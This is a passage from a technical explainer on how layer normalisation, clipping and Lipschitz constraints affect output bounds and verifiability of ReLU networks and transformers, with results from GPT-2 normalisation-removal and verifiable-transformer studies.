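for every input, however distant. The published formula is n√(CM/λ), which cannot be right. With one training point labelled 4 and a LayerNorm straight after the first layer, it gives a limit of 2, although the trained network outputs 4 at that point. The correction does not affect the conclusion that the average output stays bounded. Ziomek and colleagues extend the result to GELU, Swish and most other popular activations.

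The guarantee depends on training as well as on LayerNorm. They prove that no single bound covers all the weights that fit the training data best. A simplified version of their construction feeds LayerNorm the four numbers (R, z, -z, -R), then multiplies the second output by R/√2. The result is

Rz / √(R² + z²).

When z is much smaller than R, the output is almost exactly z, as if the LayerNorm were absent. With R = 1,000, an input of 10 gives 9.9995, and the output never exceeds 1,000. Each such network is bounded, but we can make the bound R as large as we like.

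Finite networks behaved as the theory predicts. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 units to fit a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola. The networks without LayerNorm continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with LayerNorm soon levelled off. The position of the LayerNorm made little difference. Levelling off is wrong for the straight line, and Ziomek and colleagues do not claim that LayerNorm solves extrapolation.

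They then predicted a structural measurement of proteins from nine physical and chemical features. They trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested on larger ones. The score R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average:

| Method | R², smaller proteins | R², larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
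| LayerNorm before the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| LayerNorm before the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No LayerNorm | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The network without LayerNorm made more extreme predictions, which fits the theory. But boundedness cannot be the whole explanation. XGBoost's predictions are also bounded, because decision trees are constant beyond their last split, yet it did worst on the larger proteins.

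In a second application, they predicted age from photographs of faces, training on four ethnicity labels and testing on people labelled "Others". Networks with a LayerNorm before the first hidden layer reached an R² of 0.47, those with one before every hidden layer reached 0.42, and those without LayerNorm scored lowest. The test faces were unfamiliar but not far from the training data, so this experiment gives little evidence about how the networks behave far from it.

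### Bounding the output and keeping the pieces

Without LayerNorm, the network stays exactly piecewise affine, but its output is no longer guaranteed to be bounded, and a Lipschitz bound does not restore that guarantee. A Lipschitz bound L only limits how fast the output can change with distance, so a network with L = 1 that outputs 0 at one input can output 1,000 at an input 1,000 away.

Two ReLU units can limit the output to the range from -B to B:

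clip(t) = relu(t + B) - relu(t - B) - B.

Two ReLU units can clip an output t to the range [-B, B] by computing ReLU(t + B) - ReLU(t - B) - B. When t is below -B, both units are off and the result is -B. When t is between -B and B, only the first unit is on and the result is t. When t is above B, both are on and the result is (t + B) - (t - B) - B = B. The clipped network is still piecewise affine, and it is unchanged wherever its output was already in range. Clipping never increases the distance between two outputs, so any Lipschitz bound remains valid.

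Written this way, clipping doubles the product bound, because its two layers each have norm √2. An equivalent formula avoids this by using one unit in each of two layers, with weights of 1 and -1:

clip(t) = relu(2B - relu(B - t)) - B.

We can also clip the inputs. If training inputs lie between l and u, replacing each input x with l + relu(x - l) - relu(x - u) moves any value outside that range to the nearest end of it. Every input outside the box defined by l and u then gives the same output as the nearest point on the box's surface. Any output range or Lipschitz bound proved for the box therefore holds for the whole input space.

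Clipping does not make predictions far from the training data correct. It also hides the fact that an input is unusual, unless the system reports when clipping occurs. For classifiers, clipping reduces the maximum confidence substantially only if the limit is tight. With ten classes and scores clipped between −B and B, confidence can still reach 99.96% when B = 5. Setting B = 2 caps it at 86%, but that cap also applies to familiar images.

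Ziomek and colleagues did not test clipped networks, so LayerNorm may have advantages on unfamiliar data that clipping lacks. But anyone who needs only a bounded output can get one by clipping, which keeps the network affine on polyhedral regions and lets them choose the bound in advance.

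## Can transformers be analysed in this way?

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector. Attention blocks update each vector with information from other tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each vector separately. Residual connections add each block's output to its input, and a final affine layer turns the last vector into a score for every possible next token.

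A standard transformer is not piecewise affine. Several of its components are curved, and each needs a different substitute:

| Component | Why it is not piecewise affine | Piecewise affine substitute |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | It divides by a number that depends on the input | A fixed divisor, or clipping |
| GELU or Swish | Its slope changes continuously | ReLU or leaky ReLU |
| Gated feed-forward layer | It multiplies two functions of the input | A layer without a gate |
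| Softmax | It uses exponentials | Sparsemax |
| Attention scores and averages | They multiply functions of the input | Attention weights that don't depend on the vectors |

Current models have all of these components. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen as families that use RMSNorm. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) describes the gated layers of Llama 3, which compute Swish(Wx) and Zx and multiply them entry by entry. Replacing Swish with a ReLU would not make these layers piecewise affine or globally Lipschitz. If both weights are 1, relu(x) times x equals x² for positive x, which is curved and gets steeper without limit.

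Attention isn't piecewise affine either, even if sparsemax replaces softmax. Sparsemax sets the weights to the list of non-negative numbers summing to 1 that is nearest to the scores. For two scores s and 0, the first weight is (1 + s)/2, clipped to between 0 and 1, so sparsemax is a piecewise-affine function of the scores. Suppose a token with value x attends to itself with score x² and to a token with value 0 with score 0. For x between -1 and 1, the output is x(1 + x²)/2, which is cubic in x.

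Verifiers can still bound curved functions above and below with straight lines, as alpha-beta-CROWN does for small vision transformers. But if these bounds are too loose, the verifier can't instead check a finite list of affine maps, as it could for a ReLU network.

### Why dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Dot-product attention multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. A token's score for another token is the dot product of its query with the other's key, divided by the square root of their dimension. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of the values.

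Kim and colleagues prove that this function has no finite Lipschitz constant when the inputs are unbounded. A small example shows why. Take three tokens whose vectors are the single numbers t, R and -R, and set all the weight matrices to 1. The output for the first token is

(t e^(t²) + R e^(tR) - R e^(-tR)) / (e^(t²) + e^(tR) + e^(-tR)).

At t = 0 all three scores are zero, so the weights are equal and the output is 0. A small increase in t shifts weight from -R to R. The slope at t = 0 is (1 + 2R²)/3, which is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. In general, the slope at a zero token grows with the variance of the other tokens, which has no upper limit. Kim and colleagues show that adding biases to the queries and keys doesn't prevent this.

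The steepness comes from the multiplications around softmax, not from softmax itself. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax's output changes by at most half as much as the scores do, and measures rates of up to 0.4999 on attention scores in GPT-2. In the example, the score tR changes at rate R, and the resulting weight then multiplies a value of size R, which gives R².

Attention does have a Lipschitz constant on any bounded set of inputs. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) cites a result that this constant grows like the square root of the number of tokens when the vectors have limited length. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that restricting inputs to a bounded set matters little in practice, because a model has finitely many possible inputs.

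Normalisation supplies such a limit inside the network. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm just before each attention block, so attention receives vectors of limited length even if the original inputs are huge. When ε is above zero, LayerNorm also has a finite Lipschitz constant, so the whole model does too. However, the resulting bound is too large to be useful, because the 25 LayerNorms in the smallest GPT-2 contribute a factor of about 10^62 at gain 1 and ε = 0.00001. Removing LayerNorm removes that factor, but attention then has no global Lipschitz constant unless something else limits its inputs.

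### Attention with a Lipschitz constant

Kim and colleagues' alternative, L2 attention, makes the weights depend on distance. The weight that token i gives token j is proportional to

exp(-||q_i - k_j||² / √d),

where q_i is the query, k_j is the key and d is their length. Queries and keys must share one weight matrix, because the Lipschitz constant can otherwise still be infinite. With a shared matrix, a token is at distance zero from itself, so it always gives itself at least as much weight as it gives any other token. Distant tokens get almost none. In the three-token example with R = 10, this reduces the slope from 67 to about 1.

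The Lipschitz bound for L2 attention does not depend on the magnitude of the inputs, but it grows with the number of tokens N, like √N log N for Euclidean distance.

LipsFormer, by Qi and colleagues, uses cosine attention instead. It divides each query, key and value by its length, with a small ε added inside the square root. The resulting bound is finite but loose. For 100 tokens, with all weight norms and scaling factors equal to 1 and ε = 0.00001, their formula gives about 6.4 million. Newhouse and colleagues point out that LipsFormer's published code appears to set ε to zero in this step, which may leave no finite bound.

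Both replacements are curved, so they restore a Lipschitz constant without restoring the polyhedra.

### Removing LayerNorm from a trained model

Normalisation is easier to remove than the products in attention. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) removed every LayerNorm from four GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters by replacing each LayerNorm's input-dependent standard deviation with a fixed average. This leaves an affine map, which folds into the next layer as batch normalisation does.

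Replacing all the LayerNorms at once ruined the models, so Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time and trained the model briefly after each step. They began with those before the feed-forward blocks, then replaced those feeding the queries and keys, those feeding the values, and finally the one before the output layer. An extra penalty kept the standard deviation similar across tokens. The process took 300 to 800 training steps.

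Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, remove the layers together but gradually. Each layer computes

g × (normalised vector) + (1 - g) × (vector times fixed factors),

and g falls smoothly from 1 to 0. The table compares both methods with models that kept LayerNorm and had the same amount of extra training. The figures are average prediction losses, so lower is better. OpenWebText is the dataset used for the extra training, and the Pile is a broader collection of text:

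| GPT-2 size | OpenWebText, LayerNorm kept | OpenWebText, Baroni | OpenWebText, Kanavalau | Pile, LayerNorm kept | Pile, Baroni | Pile, Kanavalau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 | 2.851 | 2.885 | 2.833 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 | 2.575 | 2.658 | 2.625 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 | 2.623 | 2.750 | 2.654 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 | 2.467 | 130.220 | 2.650 |

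Removing layer normalisation raises the loss on OpenWebText by only 0.025, so the typical probability given to the correct next token falls by about 2.5%. Baroni and colleagues found that further training did not close this gap.

The average loss of 130 on the Pile comes from a small fraction of sequences. The median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01, and 99.9% of the losses were below 49. The remaining 0.1% must therefore average more than 80,000. When Baroni and colleagues left out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the average fell to 2.40. ReLU classifiers behave similarly far from their data, where their scores grow without limit if nothing rescales them.

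Kanavalau and colleagues explain why the last LayerNorm matters most. It keeps the scores almost unchanged when the final vector gets longer. Once it is removed, a longer vector reduces the loss whenever the correct token already has the highest score, so training keeps pushing the scores up. They counter this with a penalty that pulls the vector's length towards a fixed target, rather than one that moves with each batch as in Baroni and colleagues' penalty. This may be why their XL model avoided the failure on the Pile.

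They also removed normalisation while training small models from scratch on simple stories. Removing every normalisation layer raised the loss by 0.8% to 1.8%. The largest model had 30 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the method works when training a large model from scratch.

### What removal does for interpretation

A transformer's final vector is the sum of the outputs of all its blocks. Direct logit attribution uses this to calculate how much each component contributes to a token's score, but it has to treat the last LayerNorm's divisor as fixed. Suppose two components contribute (3, 0) and (0, 4), and a layer divides their sum by its length, 5, to give (0.6, 0.8). Without the second component, the result would be (1, 0), so that component lowers the first entry by 0.4. With the divisor held at 5, its calculated effect on that entry would be zero.

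Baroni and colleagues compared these estimates with the true direct effects of attention heads (the separate attention units within a block) in GPT-2 Small. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original model and 58% after ordinary extra training. In the model without LayerNorm, it was zero, which follows from the algebra.

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if some activations from one prompt were replaced with those from another. Its error was about the same without LayerNorm, although researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused much of it. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the other nonlinear parts are probably responsible. These models still have softmax attention and GELU, so **they are not piecewise affine**, and a gradient is accurate only for small changes.

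Removing LayerNorm also made GPT-2 Medium overconfident, partly because some of its units, called "confidence neurons", had regulated confidence through LayerNorm's divisor. These neurons had a measurable effect on the loss before removal and none afterwards. Findings about a LayerNorm-free model may therefore not apply to the original.

### Replacing normalisation during training

*Transformers without Normalization* (2025) introduced Dynamic Tanh, which replaces each normalisation layer with

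γ tanh(αx) + β,

applied to each entry separately. Training adjusts α, γ and β. The function imitates the S-shaped relationship that LayerNorm often produces between its inputs and outputs.

Dynamic Tanh is curved, but it is easier to analyse than LayerNorm. Its slope is never steeper than the product of α and γ, and each output entry depends on only one input entry, so its Jacobian is diagonal. *SCALAR* (2025) therefore uses it to make a feed-forward block's Jacobian practical to compute. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm by making a simplification, and proposes a related function that treats extreme values more like normalisation does.

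In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched for better functions and settled on Derf, which uses the Gaussian error function in place of tanh. On GPT-2, the loss was 2.94 with LayerNorm, 2.97 with Dynamic Tanh and 2.94 with Derf.

One of the functions they tried is piecewise affine. It clips each rescaled entry to between -1 and 1, which two ReLU units can compute. An image transformer with this function reached 82.3% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as with LayerNorm, while Derf reached 82.8%. Without clipping, training failed. Their language-model comparison did not include clipping, but the image result suggests that a transformer can train well without a curved replacement for LayerNorm.

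### How close can a language model get?

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, replaced more of the curved parts. Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small with sparsemax instead of softmax and leaky ReLU instead of GELU, then removed all 25 LayerNorms. The standard model had a loss of 3.134. The two substitutions raised it to 3.197, and removing LayerNorm raised it further to 3.206. Using a piecewise affine normalisation layer from the start of training gave a worse loss of 3.318.

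The only remaining obstacle was that attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. These multiplications alone made exact verification of the model's original attention circuits impractical.

Somani therefore replaced the attention weights of two heads with fixed rules based on the tokens and their positions. For any prompt, the weights are then constants and the heads are affine. The task is to decide whether a quotation should close with a single or a double quotation mark. One of the two heads turned out to be unnecessary for this, so the final circuit runs from the token vectors through the first feed-forward block and the other head to the output. Somani proved that the circuit answers correctly on 1,280 listed prompts, and that its answer stays the same if each entry of the final vector changes by up to 0.01.

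This proof covers much less than a certificate for the whole model would. The 1,280 prompts could be tested one by one. The continuous part of the guarantee covers changes made after all the hidden layers, where only an affine map remains. A solver found an error on an input outside the list. For a similar task with brackets, Somani's smaller circuits each failed on at least one new prompt, and the one circuit that passed needed all 144 attention heads.

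### A linear map for one prompt

Golden takes a different approach, which leaves the model unchanged. For a particular prompt, the method records RMSNorm's divisors, the outputs of the Swish gates and the attention weights, then treats them as constants. Each remaining step is linear, and the models' linear layers have no biases, so the output becomes

J_0 x_0 + J_1 x_1 + ... + J_k x_k,

where the x_i are the token vectors and the J_i are matrices. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian. On models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, this sum matched the true output to about one part in a million.

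This resembles a ReLU network's affine map, but that map holds throughout an activation region and its coefficients are true slopes. In a transformer, the recorded values change with almost any change in the input. Take the function x² as an example. If we record one factor at x = 3 and hold it fixed, the function becomes 3x, which correctly gives 9 at x = 3. At x = 3.1 it gives 9.3, but the true value is 9.61. Its slope is also wrong, since x² has slope 6 at x = 3. Golden states that the model is not piecewise linear and that its detached Jacobian can be very different a short distance away.

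For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix y xᵀ/||x||² maps x to y, whatever function produced y. A matrix that exactly reproduces a model's output at one input is therefore not evidence that the model is simple. The detached Jacobian is useful only if its particular matrices are informative about the model.

There is some evidence that they do. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", a few directions dominated the matrices, and these corresponded to words such as "Golden", "bridge" and "highway". Golden also computed a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" and used it to alter the models' responses to other prompts. Qwen 3 then continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. This was a pilot test with three examples.

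Golden argues that nearby inputs matter less for language models, because real prompts use a fixed set of token vectors. But this also means each explanation covers a single prompt.

### Training with an enforced Lipschitz bound

Newhouse and colleagues accept the curvature and limit the steepness instead. They removed all normalisation from a transformer with 145 million parameters and kept the norm of every weight matrix below a chosen limit throughout training. They also changed three other components:

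- **Residual connections.** If a block is 1-Lipschitz, adding its output to its input can still double distances, so 24 blocks could multiply them by 17 million. With N blocks, the new connection computes (N - 1)/N times the input plus 1/N times the block's output, which is 1-Lipschitz.
- **Attention.** Dividing the scores by d instead of √d keeps them between -1 and 1 when the entries of each query and key have a root mean square of at most 1.
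- **Activation.** They used GELU divided by 1.129, its steepest slope. The original model used the square of a ReLU, which has no Lipschitz constant.

To compute a bound, they first limit how large the activations can become at each layer, starting from token vectors with a root mean square of at most 1. They then use those limits to bound the steepness of attention, and combine the bounds for all the blocks. They measure the size of a change by its largest root mean square over the tokens, so their bounds are not directly comparable with Euclidean ones.

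On Shakespeare's works, a model with about 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next character correctly 60% of the time. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been carefully tuned. Predicting tokens of web text was much harder:

| Limit on each weight norm | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
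| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| No limit, normalisation kept | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

Matching the baseline took four times as much training data and a Lipschitz bound of 10^264. That bound guarantees that the output changes by less than 1 only if the input changes by less than 10^-264. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about 10^-45, so the guarantee is worthless in practice. The constraint did help with training, which failed when the network had neither normalisation nor limits on its weights.

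The largest activations in the table, measured on a sample of 393,000 tokens of ordinary text, are far below the worst case assumed in the calculation, which suggests that the bound is loose. Small activations may also reduce computation by allowing arithmetic with fewer digits. But they do not imply that the model's true Lipschitz constant is small. For example, the three-unit spike described earlier never exceeds 1, yet its slope can be 1,000 or more. To tighten the bound, Newhouse and colleagues would have to prove that the activations stay small for every allowed input.

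The same training methods worked better on ordinary ReLU networks. Newhouse and colleagues compared two fully connected networks that each classified about 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. One had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. Lipschitz bounds alone do not show which network is more robust, so they also attacked both networks on 2,000 test images. Fooling the network with the smaller bound took larger changes to the images, and its accuracy fell more slowly as the changes grew. The two networks were also trained with different optimisers, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference.
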